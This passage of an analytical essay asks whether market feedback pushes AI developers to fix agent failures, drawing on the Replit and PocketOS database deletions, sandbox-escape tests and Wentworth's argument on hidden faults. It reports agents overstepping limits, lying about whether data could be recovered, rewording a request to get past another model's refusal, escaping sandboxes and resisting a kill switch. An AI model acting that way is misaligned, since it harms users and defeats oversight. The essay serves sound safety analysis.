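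That still leaves two quantities unknown. One is exposure, since nobody outside the AI companies knows how many agent sessions took place in either month. It probably grew a great deal, because OpenClaw and several new models built for agent work came out during the study. The other is the reporting fraction, which may have grown as well once Yue's story had taught people that such screenshots attract attention. The change in the failure rate is the 4.9-fold increase divided by the growth in exposure and by the growth in the reporting fraction:

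| Growth in exposure | Change in failure rate if the reporting fraction stayed the same | Change if the reporting fraction doubled |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.9 times higher | 2.5 times higher |
| 2-fold | 2.5 times higher | 1.2 times higher |
| 5-fold | about the same | half as high |
| 10-fold | half as high | a quarter as high |

So the same data are consistent with agents getting much worse or much better. Shaffer Shane and colleagues say that their method cannot supply the missing denominator. Tang and colleagues have one, the number of messages users sent, and found that episodes per message fell between February 2025 and April 2026, while broken constraints made up a growing share of episodes. Their data come from a different group of users, but the fall is a reason not to read the rise on X as a rise in the failure rate.

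The count has not risen steadily since then. The think tank's project became the Loss of Control Observatory, which has funding from the British government's AI Security Institute, according to OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns*. Eastern Eye's *AI is lying, bypassing safeguards and ignoring instructions* (2026) reports that the observatory recorded more than 300 incidents in July 2026, nearly double the figure for June. The July figure is about the same as that for the month to 12 March, so if the method stayed the same, the count must have fallen by nearly half by June before recovering. Changes in use, in news coverage or in what people chose to post seem likelier explanations than agents temporarily becoming twice as obedient.

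For a market signal, however, the number of failures may matter more than the rate, because buyers react to what they hear. If 300 cases become public in a month, buyers have more failures to hear about, even if agents are becoming safer per session.

### Archives and company disclosures

Archives that rely on the news record far fewer cases. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) describes the 109 entries that the AI Incident Database added between February and April 2026. The largest group, 22 entries, concerned scams that used fake images or video, and only seven entries involved failures by AI agents or similar software tools. The observatory found 319 incidents in one month of that period. The two projects use different criteria, and the database was also catching up on older events, but a gap this large suggests that a buyer who relied on news reports would miss nearly all incidents.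 Atherton says the archive covers a fraction of what happens.

AI companies see cases that no journalist or user sees. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, has gathered some of these in *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue of 44 cases in which an agent clearly acted against the user's intention. Eighteen came from METR's own tests, 24 from public documents, and two from companies that shared them anonymously. METR leaves out tests designed to provoke misbehaviour.

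The catalogue grades each case for deception and for overreach, meaning how far the agent knowingly exceeded its limits. Twenty-five cases involved some of both. In five, the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. Users in those five cases would probably have had nothing to report, so such failures hardly ever reach X. None of the 44 agents effectively disabled monitoring or erased evidence from its logs, and METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught every case. But catching a failure does not oblige the company running the monitoring to tell anyone.

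The catalogue's contents depend heavily on who chooses to publish. Of the 24 cases from public documents, 21 came from Anthropic's reports on its own models and three from an OpenAI blog post. A buyer who mistook these counts for a measure of how often each company's agents misbehave would punish Anthropic for its openness, and other companies would learn to publish less.

METR says it cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies missed or did not report. Unreported incidents are a real possibility because of the terms on which companies took part. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, for which it began the catalogue, drew on non-public information from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company could remove its own non-public information from the published version, or withdraw without anyone being told. METR also admits that, partly because it depends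 on good relations with the companies, it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor important to its conclusions.

The unpublished total appears to be large. The law firm Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026) cites an Axios report that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents in which agents had gone beyond acceptable bounds. That is far more than the 44 cases in the catalogue, though many of the incidents may be trivial and the definition differs from METR's. The *AI Round-Up* also mentions a clear correction failure on 20 September 2026, when an automated kill switch did not work and a model kept running for more than two hours until engineers stopped it by hand.

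### Why PocketOS became news

An AI coding agent's deletion of PocketOS's database in April 2026 was noticed, attributed and reported within days. The agent was supposed to be working on a test copy of the system. According to OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, it also deleted the backups, and the company was out of action for 30 hours.

The loss was easy to notice because it was sudden and total, and PocketOS's customers lost reservations and records. It was easy to attribute because the founder was watching and the agent's log recorded the command. It was easy to publicize because the main victim was a small company whose founder could speak without asking a legal department, the story needed no technical explanation, and "nine seconds" fits in a headline.

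If any of these features were missing, the case would be harder to report. If the agent had corrupted one booking in a thousand over six months, the founder might have blamed a bug or a careless employee. A bank with the same failure might have restored its data and said nothing.

An agent can also break a rule to its user's benefit. In one incident collected by Shaffer Shane and colleagues, a coding agent had to create a demonstration account. The free version of the app was too limited, so the agent used stored passwords to write a paid subscription directly into the live database. In another, Claude Code asked Gemini to transcribe a video, and Gemini refused on safety grounds. Claude Code then rewrote its request to claim that the transcript was for people with hearing impairments, and Gemini complied. In both cases the user got what they had asked for, and no one lost any data.

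These two cases became public because somebody read what the agent had done and found it alarming, so a failure can be reported even if it doesn't harm the user. But this depended on a user who was willing to read the log of a successful task. Most people have little reason to do so, and even less as the agent's record of success grows. An agent could therefore cut corners in ways its users like thousands of times for every public report. Users notice a deleted database almost at once, so market pressure will tend to act on that kind of failure first.

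### Medicine and driverless cars

Other industries use organised reporting schemes rather than relying on people with a story to tell. Medicine has had them for decades. In Britain, doctors and patients can report suspected side effects to the drug regulator through the Yellow Card scheme, and most rich countries have similar schemes.

Even so, most side effects go unreported. Lorna Hazell and Saad Shakir (2006), in *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions*, reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries that compared the number of side effects reported to such schemes with the number found by closer study. The median estimate was that 94 per cent went unreported. For serious reactions, the median was 80 per cent in some of the studies of family doctors, but the figure was still 95 per cent in several hospital studies.

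A reporting fraction of 6 per cent is twenty times the 0.3 per cent assumed at the start. With 3,650 failures a year, it would produce about 220 reports instead of 11. Medicine reaches 6 per cent with trained professionals, a standard form and a well-known regulator, none of which users of AI agents have. But agent failures may be easier to identify, because an agent usually leaves a log, while a side effect can look just like an ordinary illness. The comparison doesn't establish the fraction for agents, but it makes a figure close to 100 per cent very hard to believe.

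The schemes can still be useful when few cases are reported, because regulators can compare the mix of reports for one drug with the mix for all the others. If 10 per cent of the reports about a new drug mention liver damage, compared with 2 per cent for other drugs, the fivefold difference is a reason to investigate, even though nobody knows how many patients had the problem. The same comparison would work for AI agents. If ignored stop orders made up an unusually large share of the reports about one product, there would be reason to question its developer. This requires a common database with consistent categories, which a collection of viral posts lacks.

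Failures of driverless cars are even easier to notice and attribute. There is no human driver to blame, other road users notice when a car misbehaves, and since 2021 the American road-safety regulator has required companies to report crashes that involve automated driving systems. Companies also know how far their cars have driven, so they can calculate crash rates. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Fortune, 2026) describes an analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles by Waymo, the largest American operator, which found that its cars were in 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. Waymo did the analysis itself, but it gives a crash rate, and nobody can yet calculate a rate for the incidents on X.

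Publicity has had quick results even without a crash. Fortune reports that California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways on 11 November 2026, after several entered a stretch closed for construction and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Trying to pass the patrol cars resembles a correction failure, because the officers were in effect ordering traffic to stop. Waymo said there were no injuries or collisions. The company then suspended driverless freeway rides nationwide, for the second time that year. By the end of the month it had also issued two safety recalls, one of which still had no fix (Carscoops, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*).

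Unlike a car on a public road, an agent that works inside a company's own files usually has no witnesses other than the customer and no regulator who can act before a customer complains.

### What the law requires, and who sees the reports

Existing laws on reporting AI incidents were written with disasters in mind. Shaffer Shane and colleagues note that the European Union's AI Act sets deadlines of 2 to 15 days for reporting serious incidents. The Act defines these as incidents that lead to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. An agent that ignores an order to stop but does little damage falls well short of this definition. The duty to report falls on providers of "high-risk" systems, a category that covers uses such as hiring, credit scoring and policing,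 and developers of the most capable general-purpose models have a separate duty. The reports go to regulators, but the Act does not require regulators to publish individual cases.

California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, is more relevant. Developers of the most powerful models must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or notify an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Such incidents include loss of control of a model that causes death or injury. They also include a model deceiving its developer to escape controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, if the episode shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Unusually, this second category can apply before anyone is hurt. However, the individual reports are exempt from the state's public-records law. The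 public will see only anonymised annual summaries, starting in 2027, and these would not have had to include the PocketOS incident.

The federal government has chosen a voluntary approach. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute's digest *Trump backs AI self-policing as Australia moves to mandate incident reports* (2026) describes an accord on internal risk controls and outside audits that President Trump and leading AI companies signed in September 2026. Trump called it "morally binding" and rejected new federal rules.

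Australia, by contrast, is moving towards mandatory reporting after a delayed disclosure. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to a government portal for statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made this public only on 23 September, according to Fladgate, and OpenAI later apologised for the access and for notifying the government late. ASPI reports that the government now wants AI companies to report such incidents to the affected organisation and to the Australian Signals Directorate, its cyber-intelligence agency. It hoped to introduce legislation before the end of the year. Under such a law, OpenAI would have had to tell the people who ran the portal that an agent had got in. Another organisation deciding whether to buy the same agent would still not have learned of the incident until OpenAI or the government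 made it public.

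## How buyers respond to failures they hear about

Buyers who learn that an agent has ignored orders can switch to another seller or stay and complain. In 1970 the economist Albert Hirschman called these responses exit and voice, and the third step in the argument from scale to safety needs at least one of them to work. Exit costs the seller money, but customers may leave without explaining why, and the seller may blame its prices. A complaint can describe the fault exactly, but the seller can ignore it unless the customer can leave, sue or embarrass the company.

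Switching agents makes sense for a buyer only if there is an alternative that is likely to be better and the buyer can afford the move. Suppose a company expects its agent to delete something important once every ten years, at a cost of $50,000, which is an expected loss of $5,000 a year. A rival agent that fails half as often would save $2,500 a year, so a switch that costs $20,000 in staff time would take eight years to pay for itself. If the company can't tell which agent fails less often, it has no reason to expect any saving.

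Public reports rarely let buyers of agents compare failure rates. Switching sellers may not change the underlying model, since many companies' products run on Anthropic's Claude, including the agent that deleted PocketOS's database.

Hirschman also saw that exit can fail in a competitive market. Suppose ten sellers have the same fault, and each loses 5 per cent of its customers to the other nine every year. Each then gains about as many customers as it loses, so no seller's revenue falls and none learns that fixing the fault would be profitable.

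### CrowdStrike kept its customers but sold them less

CrowdStrike sells security software that companies install on each of their computers. On 19 July 2024, it sent out a faulty update that crashed Windows machines around the world. Latka's *CrowdStrike Revenue Grew 29% to $3.95B in Its Outage Year* cites Microsoft's count of about 8.5 million devices and says that Delta Air Lines, which later sued, cancelled more than 7,000 flights. The cause was an ordinary software error, not an agent resisting correction. But the failure was obvious, and so was who was responsible, which makes it a good test of how buyers respond once they know about a failure.

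Very few customers left after the outage. Gross retention is the share of recurring revenue a seller keeps from existing customers before counting any growth. Cybersecurity Dive reports that it was over 97 per cent in the first full quarter after the outage, down by less than half a percentage point.

That early figure is weak evidence of loyalty, because most customers had not yet had a chance to leave. CrowdStrike's contracts generally run for one to three years. If end dates are spread evenly, about a quarter of one-year contracts came up for renewal in those three months, and only a twelfth of three-year contracts. A loss of half a point across all customers could mean a loss of two points or more among those free to leave. In its annual report for the year to January 2025, CrowdStrike warned that long contracts might delay churn. The company also still counts an expired contract as recurring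 revenue while it is discussing a renewal, so some departures appear late in the figures.

But customers did not leave in large numbers. CrowdStrike (2025) reported gross retention of 97 per cent for the quarter to January 2025, and Latka gives the same figure for the next quarter. CrowdStrike (2026) said that gross retention had increased in its results for the quarter to July 2026. By then, every one-year or two-year contract in force on the day of the outage had expired.

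Customers had practical reasons to stay with CrowdStrike. Replacing security software on thousands of machines is slow and risky, and a rival's next update might be faulty too. CrowdStrike's chief executive, George Kurtz, said the largest customers still thought its technology was the best available. He had an interest in saying so, but the renewals are consistent with his claim.

The damage is easier to see in net retention, which compares what last year's customers pay now with what they paid a year ago. Unlike gross retention, it includes any growth in what they buy. The company's filings give these figures, where recurring revenue means the yearly value of subscription contracts:

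| Year to 31 January | Net retention | Recurring revenue added | Growth in recurring revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 119% | $875.5 million | 34% |
| 2025 (the year of the outage) | 112% | $806.7 million | 23% |
| 2026 | 115% | $1,010.9 million | 24% |

Churn figures alone would miss most of the change in CrowdStrike's revenue from existing customers. If gross retention was 97 per cent in both of the first two years, departures cost $3 of every $100 in recurring revenue each year. For net retention to reach 119 per cent, the remaining customers must have added $22, after subtracting any cutbacks. At 112 per cent, they added only $15, almost a third less. CrowdStrike began the year of the outage with about $3.4 billion of recurring revenue, so seven points of net retention were worth about $240 million a year, while half a point of gross retention was worth about $17 million.

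The outage probably did not cause all of the slowdown. CrowdStrike's growth had been slowing for years as the company got bigger. According to Latka, revenue growth fell from 110 per cent in fiscal 2019 to 36 per cent in fiscal 2024, the last full year before the outage. CrowdStrike says it cannot reasonably quantify the outage's precise effect.

Some of the fall also came from how the company compensated customers. It offered "commitment packages" that included discounts, extra products, professional services, flexible payment and longer subscriptions. If a customer pays $120,000 for a year and receives three more months free, the contract covers fifteen months and its annualised value drops to $96,000, even though the customer has paid the full $120,000. A customer that has received an extra product free also has less reason to buy one.

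These packages are an example of voice, since customers stayed and received better terms. The terms in CrowdStrike's list compensate customers for the last failure but don't make another less likely, though the company separately promised internal changes to prevent similar errors. A buyer who complains that an AI agent ignored an order could likewise get a discount on an unchanged agent. The discount would still give the seller a reason to avoid a repeat, but a weaker one than a contract requiring a working stop control.

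Prospective customers could respond more easily than existing ones, because they had nothing to replace and could wait. CrowdStrike reported delayed purchasing decisions and longer sales cycles. It added $224.3 million of recurring revenue in the quarter to January 2025, about a fifth less than the $281.9 million that CrowdStrike (2024) reported for the same quarter a year earlier.

This penalty did not last long. In the quarter to April 2025, the company was still adding less new business than a year earlier, according to Latka's figures. But over the year to January 2026, it added about 25 per cent more than in the year of the outage (CrowdStrike, 2026). In the quarter to July 2026, it added a record $333 million.

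Other costs rose later, while customers were coming back. Administrative expenses connected with the outage and related matters, including legal costs, increased by $82.4 million in the year to January 2026. CrowdStrike's *Form 10-Q* (2026), the quarterly report to April, still lists the outage as a continuing harm to sales and reputation. This is weaker evidence than the sales figures, because companies have legal reasons to list every risk they can think of.

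### Replit and the code freeze

In July 2025 Replit, whose agent builds software from plain-language requests, had a very public correction failure. Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for people who run software businesses, was using the agent to build an app. He had imposed a code freeze, meaning nobody should change the software until further notice. According to SFist (2025), the agent also had a standing instruction to show him all proposed changes before making them.

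The agent deleted the live database despite the freeze. According to SaaStr, this happened after nine days and more than 100 hours of work, and the database held 1,206 records of executives and at least 1,196 company profiles. The agent then told Lemkin he could not restore an earlier version. This was false, and Fortune (2025) reports that he recovered the data manually. According to TechTarget, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said the agent had lacked access to the right internal documents. That may explain the wrong answer about recovery, but it would not explain why the agent broke the freeze.

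Lemkin posted screenshots on X on 18 July. NDTV reports that he wrote, "I will never trust Replit again." The Stack quotes him asking how anyone could use a tool for real work if it "ignores all orders and deletes your database". Two days later Masad replied that the deletion was "unacceptable and should never be possible". He offered a refund and promised an investigation.

Masad also announced changes to the product. heise online's *Artificial intelligence* explains that Replit had been using the same database for previews, testing and live operation, so an agent developing an app could destroy the app's real data. Replit began separating the databases automatically and improved its system for restoring earlier versions. Masad wrote that the company had heard the "'code freeze' pain loud and clear", and it was also working on a planning-only mode in which users could discuss changes with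 the agent without risking live code.

The complaint very probably caused or at least sped up these changes, because Masad referred to Lemkin's post when he announced them and said that his team had worked over the weekend. Some of the work may have started earlier, since heise online reported soon afterwards that the database separation was already in beta testing. As with Summer Yue's inbox, the victim's prominence probably helped, because Lemkin's audience included many potential Replit customers.

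Lemkin did not stop using Replit. SaaStr later published his account of building more than ten live applications with "AI agents like Replit", and he gave a talk at Replit about 125 days of this work. What angry customers say they will do can be a poor guide to what they do, which is a reason to be cautious about surveys that ask companies whether they *would* cancel an agent after an incident. It is more useful to ask companies that have had an incident whether they cancelled, renewed on different terms or bought less.

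Replit's revenue kept rising. Masad had put it at an annualised $100 million in June 2025, and the company's figure for September was $150 million (Bort, 2025, *Replit hits $3B valuation on $150 million annualized revenue*). Separate estimates from the research firm Sacra put annual recurring revenue at $106 million in July and about $253 million in October (Asplund, *Replit at $253M ARR growing 2,352% YoY*), then $300 million at the end of the year and $525 million by April 2026 (Sacra, *Replit*).

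It is unclear whether the incident slowed this growth. Sacra estimates that revenue grew by about 31 per cent a month from the end of 2024 to July 2025, and by about 34 per cent a month from July to October. The company's own figures suggest a slowdown. It says that revenue rose from $2.8 million to $150 million in less than a year, which implies growth of more than 40 per cent a month up to June and less than 20 per cent a month from June to September. But growth of 40 per cent a month would have to slow eventually, even without the incident.

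Neither set of figures shows what would have happened without the incident, and totals can hide a lot of exit. If customers who accounted for $15 million of the June revenue had left over the incident, Replit could still have reached $150 million by September with $65 million of new business. The publicity may also have introduced new people to the product. The figures do rule out a boycott large enough to stop the company growing. Replit changed its product while sales were growing quickly, so in this case voice worked without any visible exit.

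### What share prices add

Investors respond to failures too, and an event study can measure their response. Researchers estimate how a company's shares normally move with the market, then subtract the expected return from the actual return for each day around the news. The sum of these differences is the cumulative abnormal return. It reflects everything investors expect the failure to cost, including lawsuits and repairs as well as lost customers.

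*Prioritizing Investments in Cybersecurity* (Celeny, Maréchal and colleagues, 2024) applies this method to 167 cyber incidents at 73 listed North American companies between 2012 and 2022. The shares lost an average of 0.7 to 0.9 per cent over three days, depending on the model. Most versions of this result are statistically significant by the usual calculation. But that calculation assumes that prices are no more volatile than normal around an incident, and that one company's abnormal returns are unrelated to another's.

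Even a slight relationship between companies matters. If there are n companies and the average correlation between their unexplained returns is r, the correction multiplies the margin of error by approximately

√(1 + (n − 1)r)

The 48 companies in the researchers' more restricted sample had an average correlation of only 0.012, but that is enough to widen the margin of error by about a quarter. Correcting for volatility widens it further. In one version of the analysis, the test statistic went from −2.4, past the usual threshold of about −2, to −1.0.

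The study does not rule out that incidents cost investors money. The estimated loss remained at about 0.8 per cent, and a rough calculation from the corrected statistic gives a range from a loss of more than 2 per cent to a small gain. Celeny and colleagues also found a larger average loss, 1.3 per cent, for data breaches. They tested ten types of incident, so one could look significant by chance at the lenient 10 per cent level they used for some results. However, Campbell and colleagues had earlier also found that breaches lowered share prices when they exposed confidential data.

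These incidents are only loosely comparable to failures by AI agents, because most of the companies were victims of an attack, and customers may forgive a victim more readily than a company whose own product failed. The researchers also excluded incidents at companies that sell cybersecurity, so a case like CrowdStrike's would not be in the sample.

Several studies do find that customers react. *Reassessing the market impact of cyber incidents*, a later version of the paper by Maréchal, Celeny and colleagues, describes work by Lending, Minnick and Schorno, which found that deposits fell significantly at breached banks and sales fell at other breached companies. The companies' shares were still 3.5 per cent behind after a year. Kamiya and colleagues found lower credit ratings or slower sales growth after attacks. Deposits and sales measure exit more directly than share prices do, because they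 record what customers did with their money. A three-day share-price window would miss any of these declines that investors failed to predict.

The same review gives a reason companies may not spend much on prevention. Romanosky studied more than 12,000 cyber incidents and found an average cost of $6 million but a median of only $170,000, about as much as a typical company's annual budget for computer security. A few very expensive incidents pull up the average. Most companies will experience only cheap incidents, so a manager who goes by experience will conclude that the current budget is about right.

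The one study here that deals with AI, *How artificial intelligence incidents affect banks and financial services firms* (Durongkadej, Hu and Wang, 2024), found a much larger loss. Five American companies had an average short-term loss of 21.04 per cent after AI incidents, and the financial industry as a whole had a three-day loss of 0.13 per cent. The five-company average is about 26 times the estimate for cyber incidents, but one company can strongly affect an average of five. If one company's shares fell by 85 per cent and the other four fell by 5 per cent each, the average would be 21 per cent. The five also had a higher risk of bankruptcy and weaker cash flow than companies without AI incidents. The incidents may have caused those problems, or the companies may already have been in trouble and their shares could have fallen for other reasons. The study is too small to predict what an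 ignored stop order would cost the company that sold the agent.

In a 1988 study of serious accidents at US airlines, the economists Severin Borenstein and Martin Zimmerman found little effect on demand, even though passengers hear about crashes at once, can often choose another airline and have their own lives at stake. There were only weak signs of a stronger response after the government deregulated the industry. Shareholders lost money, but far less than the accidents cost society as a whole. Passengers may have been behaving sensibly, since a single crash is poor evidence about which airline is safest. A company choosing between AI agents has the same difficulty when it hears that one of them deleted a database.

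## What developers repair after a failure becomes public

A developer may respond to a public failure without fixing its cause, so the argument's fourth step depends on what the developer changes. Suppose a coding agent deleted a customer's live database after the customer told it to change nothing. The developer could limit what the agent can reach, such as by withholding the passwords to live databases. It could patch the reported behaviour by blocking the command that did the damage or by training the model on that one case. Or it could try to change the disposition that produced the failure, which might be a tendency to put finishing the task ahead of the customer's restrictions.

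These repairs have different effects in a situation nobody has reported. Suppose another customer freezes all payments while the same agent has access to the payroll system and a deadline. The patch wouldn't help, because it concerns databases. Withholding database passwords wouldn't help either, but if the developer has also withheld the payment credentials, the money is safe whatever the agent tries. Changing the agent's disposition would protect the payroll and anything else a customer freezes, provided the change is real and carries over to new cases.

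An advantage of limiting what an agent can reach is that developers don't need to understand the failure. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that credentials can't leak from an agent's sandbox if they never enter it, whether the cause is a user, an attacker or a model that finds a "creative" path. (A sandbox is an isolated environment that restricts the files, tools and networks a program can use.) Replit set this kind of limit when it separated its test and live databases, while OpenClaw made a patch by adding to its list of stop phrases.

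However, agents need access to be useful, so a developer competing for customers has a reason to restore much of it. Sandboxes also have flaws. Anthropic says that its more capable models make fewer mistakes but are better at finding unexpected paths to a goal, often around restrictions "nobody thought to write down". Patches may therefore cover a shrinking share of what an agent can do.

### GPT-4o in April 2025

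OpenAI once had to repair a fault in a product with hundreds of millions of users. An update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, made it sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT’s sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes widespread reports that the model supported even delusions and destructive ideas. The episode is a good example of fast feedback, though it was not a correction failure, since nobody had ordered the model to stop.

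OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company released and withdrew an update in about five days. The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Staff monitored early use and user feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday it was clear to them that something was wrong. They changed the system prompt late that night to reduce the harm, and on Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

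Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran automated tests, which mostly gave good results, but none of the tests it used to decide on releases measured sycophancy. It also ran an A/B test, giving the update to a small group of users and comparing their reactions with other users'. Those who received the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI relied on the favourable results and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

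Users' reactions probably helped cause the fault as well as expose it. The update had added their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the signals OpenAI used to reward the model in training. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened the main signal that had limited sycophancy. A user may give a flattering answer a thumbs-up and still be alarmed by what the model says to other people. An agent that quietly breaks a rule to finish a task could win approval in the same way.

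The new system prompt was a patch, and the rollback removed what the update had added but left any sycophancy already present in the older version. OpenAI's staff had been discussing that risk for a while. In its first public statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI promised to refine its training techniques, which comes closest to changing the model's disposition. It later added that it would test for sycophancy before releases and treat problems such as deception as grounds for blocking a launch, even when user numbers looked good. This change in process may be the most useful repair for faults that nobody has reported, because it applies to every later model.

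Few correction failures would produce feedback this quickly. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, the fault appeared in ordinary conversations, and OpenAI had an earlier version ready to restore. If the update had caused one stop order in a million to fail, a weekend of monitoring might not have detected the problem.

### Fewer escapes from Anthropic's sandbox

There is better evidence that developers can change how an agent behaves when it has a chance to break the rules. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Anthropic tested its models in more than 1,800 scenarios with deliberately weakened sandboxes. Claude Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39 per cent of them, Mythos 5.1 in 21 per cent, and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1 per cent. Two other recent models, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5,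 did so in 3.3 and 5.1 per cent, so the improvement was not confined to one model.

*Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) appears to describe the same test. An agent gets a routine maintenance job in a sandbox with an easy-to-find hole. Something that would help it finish the job, such as a password, is outside the sandbox. The instructions may stress urgency or ask for a thorough search, but they never give permission to leave. An escape therefore breaks an implied restriction, which makes it similar to a correction failure but not a clear case of one.

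Some uses of outside material could result from innocent misunderstandings, so the researchers also counted "misaligned use", meaning use that no reasonable reading of the scenario allowed. The rate of misaligned use fell from 25.8 per cent for Mythos 5 to 12.7 per cent for Mythos 5.1, and to between 0.6 and 1.6 per cent for Mythos 5.2 and three other recent models. Those four models still looked outside the sandbox, or tried to reach something there, in 21 to 32 per cent of scenarios.

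The researchers also added a description of the sandbox and six rules to the system prompt, which reduced escapes by 68 to 96 per cent. One rule told the agent to stop and alert someone if it needed access it had not been given. The changes were much less effective on Mythos 5, which had a stronger tendency to escape. According to Clubic's *Anthropic a tendu 1 700 pièges à Claude pour voir s'il s'échappe*, Mythos 5 still left the sandbox in nearly a quarter of scenarios with the rules in place, while the recent models did so in about 2 per cent or fewer.

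Anthropic can't fully explain the improvement. It had added training that discourages crossing boundaries, and O'Rahilly told Wired that this could be a main reason, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Tests Whether AI Agents Can Be Tempted To Go Rogue* (2026). But Infobae's *Anthropic puso trampas a sus agentes de IA para ver si escapan* (2026) reports that the company does not think this training is enough to explain Mythos 5.2's behavior. A developer that doesn't know why a fault disappeared has less reason to expect the next model to be free of it.

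The newer models may also have behaved well partly because they suspected a test. The four recent ones raised that possibility in their reasoning in 43 to 67 per cent of scenarios, compared with 29 and 36 per cent for the two older ones. Suspicion that the models put into words probably does not explain the whole improvement. Take the least favourable combination, with suspicion in 67 per cent of scenarios and misaligned use in 1.6 per cent. Even if all the misuse happened in the other 33 per cent, the rate there would be about 5 per cent:

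1.6 ÷ 0.33 ≈ 4.8

That is still far below Mythos 5's overall rate of 25.8 per cent. But a model might recognise a test without writing that it has. Anthropic also can't tell whether suspicion makes its models more careful or whether the training produced both the suspicion and the care.

Suspicion could have the opposite effect. *Anthropic создала ловушку для ИИ-моделей и проверила, будут ли те нарушать запреты* (2026), a Russian report on the test, cites O'Rahilly as saying that in other experiments Claude sometimes kept to its limits better when it believed the situation was real. Anthropic says its test results do not estimate how often misuse happens in practice.

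### Where the pressure came from

Customer dissatisfaction may not push developers to prevent sandbox escapes. Most of the tasks in Anthropic's test could be completed only by escaping, so a customer who judged agents purely by finished work might have preferred Mythos 5 to its better-behaved successor.

A competitor's disclosure played a larger part in the events of summer 2026. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of a test environment and got into the live systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. This prompted Anthropic to search its own test records, according to its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published nine days later. Anthropic found three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems.

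That search covered about 141,000 transcripts but missed a fourth incident, which staff found in August while assembling records to share with METR. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company then scanned about 481 million transcripts, used Claude to review 9.2 million of them more closely, and found no other case as serious. All four incidents happened in cybersecurity tests, where there was no customer to complain.

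In another disclosure, on 4 August, the British government's AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of 43 test runs. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) says this is no longer the institute's standard practice. The testers therefore limited the model's reach, and they could do so without changing the model.

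These disclosures may not have caused the improvement in Mythos 5.2, since Anthropic could have been working on the problem already. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to work on it, because businesses might hesitate to buy an agent known for breaking into other people's systems. But the public learned of the known incidents from testers and developers who chose to look for them and publish what they found.

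OpenAI made an even earlier correction with GPT-6.1 Astra. In September 2026, Reuters reported that the company had shelved the model, which it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within authorised tasks.

A successor might then pass the same tests, but that alone would not show whether the developer had changed the disposition behind the bad results or only the behaviour the tests measured.

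### Wentworth's argument about hidden problems

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, argued in his 2022 essay *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* that repeated repairs can make faults harder to find. Engineers normally try a design, see what goes wrong and fix it. Wentworth accepts that people will probably survive advanced AI if this method works on it, but he worries that the method fails when developers can't see the problem.

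In one hypothetical case, a software executive pays developers to reduce the number of error messages on a dashboard. The developers can earn the money by making the software fail silently. The dashboard shows fewer errors, but customers have as much trouble as before, and probably more over time, because nobody repairs faults that produce no message.

Wentworth thinks reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way of training language models, has the same flaw. People judge what a model has done, and training makes the behaviour they approve of more likely. If people consistently overlook some kind of fault, training can favour behaviour that contains it. In one case, an AI system that was supposed to grasp a ball learned to hold its hand in front of the ball, so that it appeared to a human observer to be grasping it. Training rewarded whatever looked right, so the system didn't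 need to be clever or intend to deceive anyone.

Suppose a developer responds to correction failures by training an agent until users stop complaining that it ignores stop orders. The training would reward the agent for stopping, but also for reporting that it had stopped while a process it started kept running in the background.

In the comments, one reader objected that Wentworth had set up a false choice between a method that works and one that fails. The reader argued that training on human feedback fixes some problems and hides others, so it may still help overall. A made-up example shows how both could be right. Out of 100 failures, users would notice 80 and miss 20. If training removes 90 per cent of the noticeable failures and 10 per cent of the others, 8 noticeable and 18 hidden ones remain. The total has dropped from 100 to 26, but the hidden share has risen from 20 to 69 per cent.

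Training can also turn noticeable failures into hidden ones. If this happened to a third of the 72 noticeable failures that went away, there would be 42 hidden failures, more than twice as many as at the start. Users would still see the same 90 per cent improvement.

Wentworth replied that companies fix visible problems anyway. Customers complain, engineers file bug reports, and the company collects the bad cases and trains the model to avoid them. He therefore saw little value in safety researchers working on the same method. He thus conceded much of the market argument for faults that people can see. He disagreed about hidden faults, and he put the probability that iterative design fails to align very advanced AI close to 1.

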